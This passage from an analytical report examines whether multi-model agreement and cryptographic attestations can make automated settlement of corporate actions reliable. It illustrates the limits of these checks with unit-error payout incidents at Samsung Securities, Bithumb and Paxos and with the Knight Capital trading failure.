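Several smaller studies from this year found similar patterns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes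 in 100 tutoring conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76–0.78 with one another and 0.52–0.60 with a human answer key. That answer key may be unreliable, because the human raters had initially agreed with each other less than the models did.

Most of these tests offered only a few possible answers, and when there are just two, any two wrong answers match. A share ratio or a payment date can be wrong in many ways, so unrelated errors would rarely produce the same value. Agreement on such a field is therefore somewhat better evidence of correctness than agreement on a multiple-choice question. But many plausible errors in corporate actions aren't random. If the instructions don't explain the difference between "new shares for old" and "additional shares for existing", three models could easily put the Harrow Mills ratio under the same wrong code.

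### Three models on 1,189 prediction-market questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports the experiment closest to settlement. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, so somebody has to decide whether it did. Kota gave three models 1,189 questions that the exchange Kalshi had already settled. The models were GPT-5 nano (which some of the paper's tables call GPT-4o), DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and all three received the same packet of up to ten web sources per question. In one design, the models answered separately and then voted. In the other, they read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote.

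The best single model was right on 82.4% of the questions. A majority vote of the three separate answers was right on 82.9%. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right on 83.4%, or about 12 more questions than the best model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 91%.

The debate design scored only 76.1%. Kota's explanation is that confidently wrong models led the others to abandon correct answers. But the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't account for a drop of about 80 correct answers. Most of the gap must have existed before any model was shown another's reasoning. When all three models agreed in the debate design's first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the voting design. The prompts may have differed in a way that affected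 accuracy. The experiment gives no reason to expect debate to help, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

The more important result for unattended settlement is that the models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. In the voting design, they were unanimous on 978 questions and right on 88.3% of them, so about 114 unanimous answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, there would have been about seven. When the models split, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. There was therefore a very good reason to call in a person when the models disagreed, but their agreement alone was a poor basis for payment.

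Confidence helped to separate correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. On the 563 questions where the models agreed and their average confidence was above 0.91, they were right 97.9% of the time. At that rate, about one payout in 47 would be wrong. Kota set the 0.91 cut-off at the median for the same questions, so it might work less well on new ones.

Some of the unanimous errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. All three models wrongly answered no because none of their ten sources mentioned him as a host. Another question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models rated the cuts as probably large enough, but answered no because no source confirmed that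 a bill had become law. Kota classes this as a shared bias. It also looks like reasonable caution, since Kota's design allowed only yes or no, so the models couldn't report that the evidence was insufficient.

### Checks that don't depend on the same reading

Comparing the outputs of several models catches an error that only one of them makes, but it is less reliable when the document is ambiguous. The models may disagree, which alerts someone to the ambiguity, or they may all produce the same interpretation, leaving the ambiguity unnoticed.

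When models disagree, the instructions may be at fault. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) used models to extract facts from judgments, including the reason for a check. The models disagreed about whether erratic driving meant suspected intoxication or a traffic violation, and so did the human annotators. A clearer rule in the instructions might settle that, but adding more models wouldn't. The study also found that repeated runs of one model generally agreed with one another more than with other models or the human answer key, so running the same model again is a weak test of whether a record is right.

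Agreement between models can't expose a forged press release, however good the models are. In *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, Caldarelli (2025) argues more generally that AI can help filter and compare data from oracles but can't remove the need to trust an outside source.

Rule-based checks can add some independence, because arithmetic isn't prone to the same errors as reading. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC tested such checks on invoices and advertising order forms. Their system compared each extracted value with the output of separate text-recognition software and checked whether the value appeared in that field's usual place on the page. It also applied rules, for example that the net amount plus tax must equal the gross amount.

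The team scored each method on how well it ranked correct values above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Asking one model five times and counting matching answers scored between 0.54 and 0.73, since a model that misreads a field often misreads it the same way every time. The combined checks scored at least 0.91, and adding a second model changed the scores by less than 0.01. The full system could approve 49–72% of fields automatically while keeping errors among the approved fields to 10% or less. A 10% error rate is much too high for moving securities, and a stricter limit would leave more fields for people to check.

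For Harrow Mills, a simple rule could check the record against the number of shares outstanding. If the press release gives 50 million shares before the split and 100 million after it, software can reject a record of a three-for-one split, which would imply 150 million. This works only if the press release includes both totals, and it would miss a careful forgery in which the totals are consistent. A notice from the exchange where the shares are listed could expose the forgery, but only if the exchange had confirmed the split with the company rather than copying the press release.

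The market price is another check. Harrow Mills shares begin trading at about $40 on 17 May, the day before DTC credits the new shares. They would trade at about $27 after a three-for-one split, and would probably still be near $80 if the split were a hoax. The custodian's software could hold back the credit until the price matched the ratio, without anyone rereading the announcement. This check would be useless for a dividend worth 1% of the share price, because an error that small could be lost in normal daily price changes.

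## What a cryptographic attestation proves about a record

An exchange's notice is a good check on Harrow Mills's press release only if the notice is genuine and unaltered. A cryptographic attestation can provide strong evidence that it is both. But a firm that calls a record "verified" could mean any of four things, and the custodian ultimately cares about the last.

| Claim | What supports it | Whom or what the recipient still has to trust |
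|---|---|---|
| This text came from that website | A web proof | Whoever witnessed the connection |
| This program or model turned the text into this record | Protected hardware | The chip maker and whoever houses the server |
| This program or model turned the text into this record | A mathematical proof of the computation | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
| This institution confirmed the record | A digital signature | The institution's care with its key and its checks |
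| The record is true | None of these alone | Evidence from outside the document |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a weather site to illustrate the difference between a record's source and its truth. An oracle can ensure that a report of rain in New York came from a particular site, but not that it is raining there. The paper also describes cameras that attach a signed statement of origin to each picture. If someone photographed an AI-generated image on a screen, the camera would correctly certify the result as an authentic photograph.

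### Proofs of what a website displayed

Browsers reach most websites through TLS, the encryption behind the "s" in "https". The browser checks the site's certificate to confirm it has reached the right domain, and the two then agree on secret keys. The site uses a shared key to attach a code to everything it sends, which lets the browser detect tampering. But the user's computer has the same key, so the user could write a false page and compute a valid code for it. A saved session is therefore no more convincing to outsiders than a screenshot, as TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) points out.

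Web proofs solve this problem by adding a witness to the session while it is happening. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, published one such design. TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, works in much the same way:

1. The user's computer and the witness set up the connection together. Each has only part of the secret key, and the website sees an ordinary visitor.
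2. The user requests the page with the witness's help and commits to the encrypted reply, which means that the user can't change it later.
3. If other people will need convincing, the witness signs a statement about the session. A witness in this role is called a notary.
4. The user reveals selected parts of the page, with a proof that they match the committed reply, and keeps the rest hidden.

A dishonest user who reveals only an excerpt of a page could misrepresent its context. If a Harrow Mills page lists several dividends, the user could present last year's record date as this year's. DECO addresses this by also proving where the excerpt appears in the page.

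Anyone who wasn't in the session has to trust that the notary didn't help the user invent it. Smart contracts can't join a web session, so they always depend on somebody's signature. TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries, so that a dishonest user would have to corrupt enough of them to reach the required number. But adding notaries doesn't make the website's data more accurate. Zhang and colleagues write: "We assume an honest server, so R is the ground truth", where R is the server's reply. That assumption is sensible in a paper about transmitting data, but a firm that makes payments based on the data can't take the server's honesty for granted.

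In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), proving a very small page took 3.6 seconds on fibre and 14.5 seconds on cable. A faster mode, in which the witness relays the encrypted traffic instead of sharing the key, took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. In this mode, someone who diverts the connection between the witness and the website can deceive the witness, so TLSNotary recommends the slower mode when the stakes are high. Either would be fast enough for a dividend that a company announces weeks in advance. The software supports only TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. In a roadmap, PSE, the foundation's lab that develops the software, scheduled the first production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

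A web proof may also be more than a firm needs for a press release. Much of the cryptography protects private information, and TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a more efficient method for public data, having an intermediary read the page directly. Several oracle operators could each download the Harrow Mills announcement and sign what they found. Web proofs are more useful for facts behind a login, such as whether a customer's bank shows an invoice as paid.

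Web proofs can also cover a request to a language model. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) attached them to requests sent to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The first message in a conversation took 16–77% longer than it did without a proof, and the 32nd took about two to eight times as long, because each request resent the whole conversation. Extracting a record might need only one message, but a press release is longer than the 500-byte prompts used in the tests. The proof shows that the text came from the company's service but can't show which model the company ran, and Grigor and colleagues explicitly assume that the service behaves as specified.

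### Proofs of how software processed it

Protected hardware, which the industry calls a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that isolates a program so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what it is doing. The chip maker's system signs a statement that links the program's output to a fingerprint of its code, and people elsewhere can check that statement.

Town Crier, an early oracle of this type that began as an academic project, ran its program inside Intel's protected hardware. Given a website and a question, the program connected to the site over TLS, read the page, worked out the answer and returned it with the hardware's attestation. The system could therefore support the claims that the data came from the site and that the program processed it unaltered. According to Town Crier's *FAQ*, users still had to trust the website, because Town Crier "cannot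 fix corrupted data sources… yet". Its developers planned to combine several sources, a safeguard that would not have depended on the hardware.

Newer hardware can protect a language model too. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's protected mode slows a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) by less than 7%, and barely slows one with 70 billion. They also report that Chainlink has built Town Crier and DECO into its Runtime Environment, the software that coordinated the models in the corporate-action trial.

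Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, already uses a smart contract to release the cryptocurrency once its system attests that the buyer has paid. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes Peer's move from web proofs to protected hardware run by Amazon. The move cut the time per payment from about 30 seconds to less than one. Previously, Peer alone held the signing key, so one compromised operator could have approved a payment that never happened. Forging an approval now requires compromising Amazon's system.

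TLSNotary, which develops a rival method and admits that it isn't neutral, accepts that forgery has become harder but objects that users' login credentials now pass through someone else's machine. Its more important point for settlement is that a fingerprint identifies a program without showing that the program is honest. To establish that, somebody has to read the source code, rebuild the program and compare fingerprints. Peer had promised to publish its code but had not done so when TLSNotary wrote in June. The fingerprint also doesn't show that the code is correct. If custody software mistakenly applies the Harrow Mills split twice, protected hardware will still attest that the program ran as written.

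In October 2025, researchers reported that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection on current Intel and AMD chips, and SecurityWeek quoted them as saying that this also broke attestation for Nvidia's chips. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) both responded that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks, and AMD plans no fix. A custodian that relies on protected hardware therefore also has to trust the data centre's staff and physical security.

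A mathematical proof of the computation removes the need to trust the hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the parameters, so it cannot swap in another model unnoticed. The owner then runs the model on the announcement and generates a proof that the output follows from that input and the committed parameters. The recipient can check the proof without rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the parameters secret, which matters to companies whose models are their main asset.

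Such proofs used to take far too long for most purposes, but proving times have fallen quickly. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove a run of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still called the overhead prohibitive. Three months later, *Sable* (2026) reported 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 16 to 24 milliseconds a token. At that rate, it would take 30 to 50 seconds to prove a 2,000-token run, which is enough for a short press release and its record. Part of the improvement comes from a faster graphics card. Checking a proof takes less time than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that verifying a zkLLM proof for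 a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.4 seconds.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they might reveal something about a secret model. *Sable* describes a competing zero-knowledge system, FlashProve, with a similar cost per parameter. But FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens of context, far too few for the 51-page earnings report on which the models gave different answers in Chainlink's first trial. A firm that uses a closed model also can't generate the proof itself, because only the model's owner has the parameters. Chainlink would have needed the cooperation of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

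A proof that took less computation would still not detect misreadings. If a model puts the Harrow Mills ratio under the code for additional shares, the proof will be valid and will show only that this model produced the incorrect record.

### Signatures by a named institution

An institution signs a record with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this record, since changing a single digit makes the signature invalid. Signing a record and checking the signature take a fraction of a second, so nearly all the cost is paying someone to review the record before signing.

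Caldarelli uses the example of diplomas that MIT records on a blockchain. Anyone can upload a fake MIT diploma, but without the university's key they can't sign it as MIT. Caldarelli accepts that the signature doesn't make the contents true, but considers it laughable that MIT would issue a fake diploma. That is fair for deliberate fraud but less reassuring about mistakes, because a registrar can enter the wrong degree and sign it in good faith.

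A signature also can't show how carefully anyone checked the record. It is equally valid whether an employee compared every field with the board's resolution or clicked "confirm" 200 times in a morning. A thief with the institution's key could also produce a valid signature.

Harrow Mills could sign its own records. Caldarelli describes oracle software that lets the data's original owner publish it directly, which removes the intermediaries who might alter it. But if a company's files contain the wrong date, the company will sign that date.

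### A wrong date that passes every check

Suppose Harrow Mills declares a dividend of 50 cents a share. The board sets a record date of 10 September, and the company reports it correctly to the exchange. An employee then enters the date as 17 September on the company's website. A fund sells 20,000 shares on 14 September, and they leave its account the next day. The fund held the shares on 10 September, so the $10,000 dividend belongs to it, and the buyer paid a price that excluded the dividend. Payment software that uses the website's date will send the money to the buyer.

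The web proof passes because the company's site did display 17 September. The computation proof passes because the model copied the date accurately. Three models return the same date because the page is clear, and every oracle node signs the result. Software then writes the record to a blockchain, where nobody can alter it. Writing about labels for AI-generated content, Allen and colleagues say a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". The same problem arises when an oracle accurately reports a manipulated market price.

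Whether requiring an institution's signature stops the payment depends on which sources its employee checks. In a process like Chainlink's second trial, an employee attesting to this record who compares it only with the website will find that they match exactly and sign. One who telephones the company secretary or looks up the exchange's notice will find the date given as 10 September and refuse to sign.

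The second source must have obtained the date separately. The transfer agent is well placed because it has to know which day's shareholder list to use and would normally get that instruction from the company. So the custodian should ask whether the signer would have noticed if the website was wrong. If not, the signature adds very little evidence that the date is right.

Nobody can make a million phone calls a year, but software can compare the website with the exchange's notice and hold the payment when they differ. Attestations help by making it hard for one forger to supply both documents. If a firm can make only one improvement, a second source is probably more useful than a stronger proof of the first. An unsigned copy of the exchange's notice would have revealed this error, which cryptography applied to the website could not have done.

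An institution may also have to pay for its mistakes. TLSNotary mentions notaries that put up collateral and lose it if they misbehave, but a notary that truthfully attests to an incorrect page hasn't misbehaved. An institution that confirms the dividend's terms could agree to compensate anyone who relies on them, which would give it a financial reason to make the telephone call. Such agreements are mostly hypothetical so far. If an attestor signs under a disclaimer like DTC's, the fund will know whom to complain to but may be unable to recover the $10,000.

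### What provenance is still good for

Someone could reasonably object that this example understates the value of attestations. Most companies post the right date, and Allen and colleagues note that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. On this view, the realistic danger is forgery, and proof of origin is the right defence.

The objection is largely correct about forgery. An impostor who publishes a fake announcement on a lookalike domain can't obtain a web proof that names the real domain. To get one, the impostor would have to break into the company's site, deceive or corrupt the witness, or obtain a false certificate, all of which are harder than sending a convincing PDF. If software acts only on announcements with such a proof, there is much less reason to forge them.

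Provenance also narrows disputes. Without it, the fund might blame the custodian, which might blame the model, while Harrow Mills corrects its website and denies that the wrong date ever appeared. A web proof with a reliable timestamp shows whether it did. A proof of the computation rules out tampering with the model's output, and comparing the output with the attested page shows whether the model misread it. In this case, the dispute would be between Harrow Mills and whoever chose to pay based on its website alone.

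Corrections also become quicker. If every record carries a fingerprint of the page it was made from, a depository can find and suspend all the records made from a faulty page without asking each firm where its data came from. This works only before the payments become final.

A web proof stays valid after the page changes. If Harrow Mills corrects its website on 13 September, a proof from 12 September still shows what the page displayed on the 12th, and software that checks only the signature will accept it. The software should also check the proof's age and fetch the page again shortly before it pays.

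## Samsung Securities in 2018 and Bithumb in 2026: a wrong unit in a payout

On 6 April 2018, Samsung Securities, a South Korean broker, credited its own employees with 2.8 billion shares that didn't exist. On 6 February 2026, Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin that it didn't have. In both cases, an employee entered the right number with the wrong unit, and software carried out the instruction. Neither case involved a language model or a forged document, but a language model that misread a unit could produce the same record.

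### 1,000 won becomes 1,000 shares

Samsung Securities owed the members of its employee share plan a cash dividend of 1,000 won per share. Lee, in *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months*, reports that the company instead credited 1,000 shares for every share held, or 2,812,950,000 in all. The plan must therefore have held about 2.8 million shares, and the correct dividend would have been about 2.8 billion won ($2.5 million). The credited shares were worth 111.9 trillion won (about $100 billion) at the previous day's closing price. They amounted to more than 30 times the roughly 89 million shares the company had in issue, and tens of times the maximum its articles of incorporation allowed.

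A dividend paid in shares is a normal corporate action, so the software accepted the entry as valid. According to *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018), by South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, brokers checked their total balance of each stock but didn't compare it with the sum of their investors' holdings, which made it hard to find errors in individual accounts quickly. A court later found that Samsung Securities had no internal monitoring mechanism for its employee dividend system, according to The Korea Times (2021).

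After the company recognised its mistake, it took 37 minutes to halt trading in the shares and almost an hour to remove them from employees' accounts. By then, 22 employees had placed orders to sell 12.08 million shares, and 16 of them had sold 5.01 million. The share price fell by as much as 11.7%, and trading volume rose to more than 40 times the previous day's.

The employees never received the money from their sales. Yoo explains in *Former Samsung Securities Employees Who Sold 'Ghost Stocks' Receive Increased Fines* that the trades had not yet settled, so the company could intervene before the employees withdrew it. But the buyers had bought five million shares in good faith, so Samsung Securities, like the custodian in the Harrow Mills example, had to find shares it had never held.

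The Korea Times (2018) reported that in July 2018 the regulator barred Samsung Securities from serving new investors for six months, suspended its chief executive for three months and fined the company 144 million won (about $129,000). The company also spent about 9.5 billion won compensating investors. Courts convicted eight employees over the sales, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions (Kim, *Former Samsung Securities Employees Convicted by Supreme Court for 'Ghost Stock' Sales*).

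Investors who had sold during the price fall spent years in court. In 2021, a judge awarded three of them half their losses. The judge blamed the company's poor controls but reduced the award because the employees had committed crimes and because it was hard to prove what had moved the share price. The largest claim came from the National Pension Service, the country's public pension fund. According to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*, the Supreme Court ordered Samsung Securities in 2026 to pay the fund about 1.86 billion won ($1.31 million), again limiting its liability to 50% of the assessed damages. The court held the company responsible, as an employer, for what its employees did with the shares. The award was about 6% of the 29.9 billion won the fund had originally sought.

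### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

Bithumb ran a promotion in which customers opened "random boxes" to win 2,000 to 50,000 won. The prizes should have cost 620,000 won, roughly $400. An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and most winners received 2,000 bitcoin each. Digital Today (2026) values the total at about 60.8 trillion won, or roughly $40 billion.

Reports give the number of people involved as either 695 or 249. The larger figure comes from Bithumb's own notice, quoted in Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*, that it was paying rewards to 695 people. The figures probably differ because some customers never opened the boxes they bought. The Asia Business Daily's *They Promised 2,000 Won, but Hundreds of Billions Landed* reports that about 700 customers bought boxes but only about 240 opened them and received bitcoin. The total payout of 620,000 bitcoin supports this explanation. At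 a minimum of 2,000 bitcoin each, 695 people would have received at least 1.39 million. For 249 people, the minimum is 498,000, which leaves 122,000 for larger prizes.

Bithumb's most recent figures showed 42,619 bitcoin belonging to customers and 175 of its own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Its system didn't block a payout more than 14 times the combined total, and one person's approval was enough to release it. Bithumb has since promised to require at least two approvals, although several people at Citigroup once approved the same mistaken payment.

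The company made the error at 7:00 p.m. and noticed it at 7:20. It began blocking trading and withdrawals at 7:35 and had blocked every affected account by 7:40. In the meantime, 86 customers sold some of the bitcoin, and its price on Bithumb fell from about 98 million won to 81 million.

Bithumb took back 618,212 bitcoin, or 99.7% of the total, from customers' accounts. Customers had sold the other 1,788, and Bithumb used its own assets to make up the difference. It presumably had to buy some bitcoin to do so, as it had owned only 175. By 9 February, it had not recovered the value of 125 bitcoin from the sellers. They had moved about 3 billion won to bank accounts and apparently exchanged most of the rest for other cryptocurrencies.

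Bithumb promised customers who had sold at the depressed price the full difference plus 10%, and promised 20,000 won to everyone logged in at the time. This compensation had cost it about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) by June, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026), which is based on data that the exchanges and a regulator gave to a member of parliament.

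Inspectors found that Bithumb's rivals had similar weaknesses. Three of the country's five main exchanges compared their ledgers with the assets in their wallets only once every 24 hours, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). A lawmaker said at a hearing covered by Financial News (2026) that Bithumb was one of the three and that its larger rival Upbit ran the comparison every five minutes. The exchanges also lacked an adequate kill switch to stop transactions when ledger and wallet balances differed, and most had weak controls over payouts that staff entered by hand.

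The inspection of Bithumb itself ended on 6 March and found deficiencies in its internal controls. No penalty had followed by mid-September. 홍 (2026) reported in *FIU 제재심 멈췄다…가상자산 거래소 '사업자 갱신' 해 넘기나* that the government's financial intelligence unit had postponed the meetings of its sanctions committee and that some members expected them to resume in 2027. The unit said it was following its normal procedure.

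### Paxos and six extra zeros

On 15 October 2025, Paxos made an even larger mistake with PayPal's stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to be worth one dollar. Paxos issues the token and normally creates ("mints") tokens when customers deposit dollars and destroys ("burns") them when customers withdraw. That afternoon it minted $300 trillion worth, a bit more than twice the world's annual economic output, according to American Banker's *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error*.

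In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Paxos Accidentally Mints $300 Trillion ‘Excess’ PayPal Stablecoin*, Paxos said that it had minted the excess tokens during an internal transfer at 3:12 p.m., "immediately identified the error" and burned them. It called this an internal technical error and said that customers' funds were safe, but didn't say how it noticed the error. Blockchain records show that Paxos burned the tokens 22 minutes after minting them.

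The likely cause was another confusion of units. Falk, in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, puts the intended amount at 300 million, a millionth of what Paxos created. The blockchain records this token in millionths, so one token is stored as 1,000,000. Falk thinks an employee multiplied the amount by a million to account for this, and the software then multiplied it by a million again. The size of the error fits this explanation exactly, but Paxos hasn't published enough about its software to confirm it.

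Falk also questions why Paxos gave minting authority to a wallet it used for everyday transfers. The remedies Falk suggests include setting a hard limit in the smart contract and requiring several signatures for large amounts.

### Comparing the payout with what exists

Software would have stopped all three payouts if, before executing each record, it had added up everything it was about to credit and compared the total with what existed or what the payer held.

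| Firm | Total credited | Comparison | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Securities | 2.81 billion shares | 89 million shares in issue | 32 |
| Bithumb | 620,000 bitcoin | 42,794 bitcoin held | 14 |
| Paxos | 300 trillion tokens | 6.4 billion tokens ever minted from its other addresses | 47,000 |

The check needs no judgement about what a reasonable dividend or prize would be, and it works equally well whether a person or a language model wrote the record. It also takes little work, because the firms already had the figures on the right-hand side or could easily have looked them up.

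Bithumb was paying for the promotion itself, so the right comparison was with its own 175 bitcoin, and that check would have blocked even a single prize of 2,000 bitcoin. A check against all the bitcoin on the exchange, almost all of which belonged to customers, would have worked only because there were so many winners. If 20 customers had opened boxes and received 2,000 bitcoin each, the total would have been 40,000, which is less than the exchange held. A check against the world's supply of about 20 million bitcoin would have missed the actual error.

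Smaller errors are much harder to catch this way. Suppose Harrow Mills declares a dividend of $0.25 a share and a language model records it as $0.52, perhaps because it transposed the digits or read the wrong column. The fund with 20,000 shares should receive $5,000 but gets $10,400. Harrow Mills and the fund's custodian both have far more cash than that, so the payment passes. A tighter ceiling based on previous dividends might catch it, but would also stop genuine special dividends. A person or a current language model glancing at Bithumb's prize of 2,000 bitcoin would probably have seen that it was absurd, but a dividend of $0.52 looks plausible.

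The custodian would catch this error if it compared the cash it received with the cash it was about to credit, as with the shares in the split, but only if it waited for the cash to arrive before crediting its customers. The comparison also fails if Harrow Mills's paying agent used the same wrong figure and sent too much. In that case, only a second source for the dividend would help.

### Why most of the value came back

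In both Korean cases, customers or employees sold less than 0.3% of what they had received by mistake. A quick response helped, but the firms recovered the rest mainly because it consisted of entries in ledgers they controlled. Samsung Securities could remove shares from its employees' accounts without asking them. Bithumb could do the same with bitcoin because this kind of exchange records customers' trades as balances in its own database and keeps the actual coins in separate wallets. Crediting 620,000 bitcoin changed balances in that database without moving any coins on the blockchain.

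This also limited how much bitcoin could have left Bithumb. The imaginary coins could not be withdrawn, but customers could have used their inflated balances to withdraw real ones until the wallets were empty. The real coins were worth about 4.2 trillion won, or nearly $3 billion, and almost all of them belonged to other customers. Blocking withdrawals at 7:35 was therefore far more important than correcting the ledger later.

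Paxos's tokens were on a public blockchain, but Paxos had minted them into its own wallet, so it could burn them. If they had gone to an outsider, as happened when an AI agent later made a thousandfold error with other tokens, correcting the mistake would have been much harder.

Deleting the entries couldn't undo trades with other people, so it didn't reverse the losses of investors who sold Samsung Securities shares at the bottom or Bithumb customers who sold real bitcoin at 81 million won. The firms later had to compensate them, and Samsung Securities was still in court with some of those investors eight years after the error.

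### What Korea changed and what it has proposed

The regulator's 2018 plan would require brokers to make the missing comparison before the market opens each day, by verifying that their total balance of stocks equals the sum of their investors' holdings. The plan also set a hard limit on manual transfers of shares, giving 5% of a company's shares or 6 billion won as examples, and called for an "emergency button" to stop erroneous trades. Its most useful change was to separate cash dividends from share dividends and route the cash through banks' payment systems, so that an employee paying a cash dividend would use a system that can't pay out shares.

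Those limits would have stopped the Samsung Securities payout, which was many times larger than they allowed, but not the Harrow Mills error. The fund received 10,000 extra shares, which were worth $400,000, about a tenth of the 6 billion won limit, and made up 0.01% of the company's shares.

The plan covered securities firms and did not prevent Bithumb from making almost the same mistake eight years later. Lee Chan-jin, head of the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspected Bithumb, told the February hearing that the law didn't make internal control standards for exchanges enforceable.

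In April 2026, the five main exchanges and the regulator agreed that exchanges would compare their ledgers with their wallets every five minutes, and that a large mismatch would trigger an automatic kill switch. Software would also block any payout whose unit or quantity differed from the original plan, and a third party would cross-check the entry. The industry was to finish changing its own rules that month and upgrade its systems by May.

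A five-minute comparison would have exposed Bithumb's error by about 7:05, 15 minutes before the company noticed it and around 25 minutes before the price reached its low. The check on units is better because it works before anyone is paid. It would also catch a wrong prize small enough for Bithumb to afford, unless whoever entered the plan had made the same mistake.

The government also wants to put stronger duties into law. Two days after the payout, the Financial Services Commission proposed strict liability for losses caused by errors in an exchange's data processing, which would make the exchange pay even if it was not at fault (*FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts*, 2026). The regulator published the main terms of a bill on 24 November. According to a Yonhap news agency report by 유 and 김 (2026), *디지털자산업자, 해킹 피해 과실 없어도 배상…금융사 수준 규제*, the bill would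 make digital-asset firms liable without fault for hacks and system failures, with exceptions for users' deliberate or grossly negligent acts and for cases set out in the firm's terms. It would also require constant checks of users' assets and allow fines of up to 10% of revenue when a firm breaches its duty to keep its systems safe and an accident results.

The National Assembly still had to debate the bill at that point, according to 윤 (2026), in *거래소 대주주 지분 20% 제한⋯스테이블코인 은행 주도*. An exchange might use the exception for a firm's own terms to shift losses back to its customers, depending on how the final text limits that exception. It's also not obvious that a "system failure" includes a case like Bithumb's, in which the software correctly carried out an employee's mistaken instruction. If it does, a customer who sold at the low would no longer have to prove that the exchange's controls were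 inadequate, but might still have to show how much of the loss the mistake had caused.

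## Knight Capital in 2012 and the rules for software that trades

In both Korean cases, an employee entered a wrong instruction and software carried it out. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million even though its customers' instructions were correct. They had placed 212 ordinary orders, and one of Knight's servers filled them again and again for about 45 minutes. Custody software that applies the Harrow Mills split twice makes the same type of mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case, explains the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

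### The server that a technician missed

Knight's order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, from the firm's other systems. It then sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop the child orders once the parent order was filled.

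Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

In 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange retail order program that would start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

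On the morning of 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled but didn't pass this information to the router. The router generated millions of child orders from 212 parent orders placed by customers. These resulted in more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

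Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Its trading also moved the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume, so some outside investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

### Ignored emails, unenforced limits and a harmful repair

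Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails began at about 8:01 a.m., triggered by some customers' orders for early trading. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. An email like this is an even weaker check than a pop-up warning that a trader can dismiss, because the order goes ahead whether or not anyone sees it.

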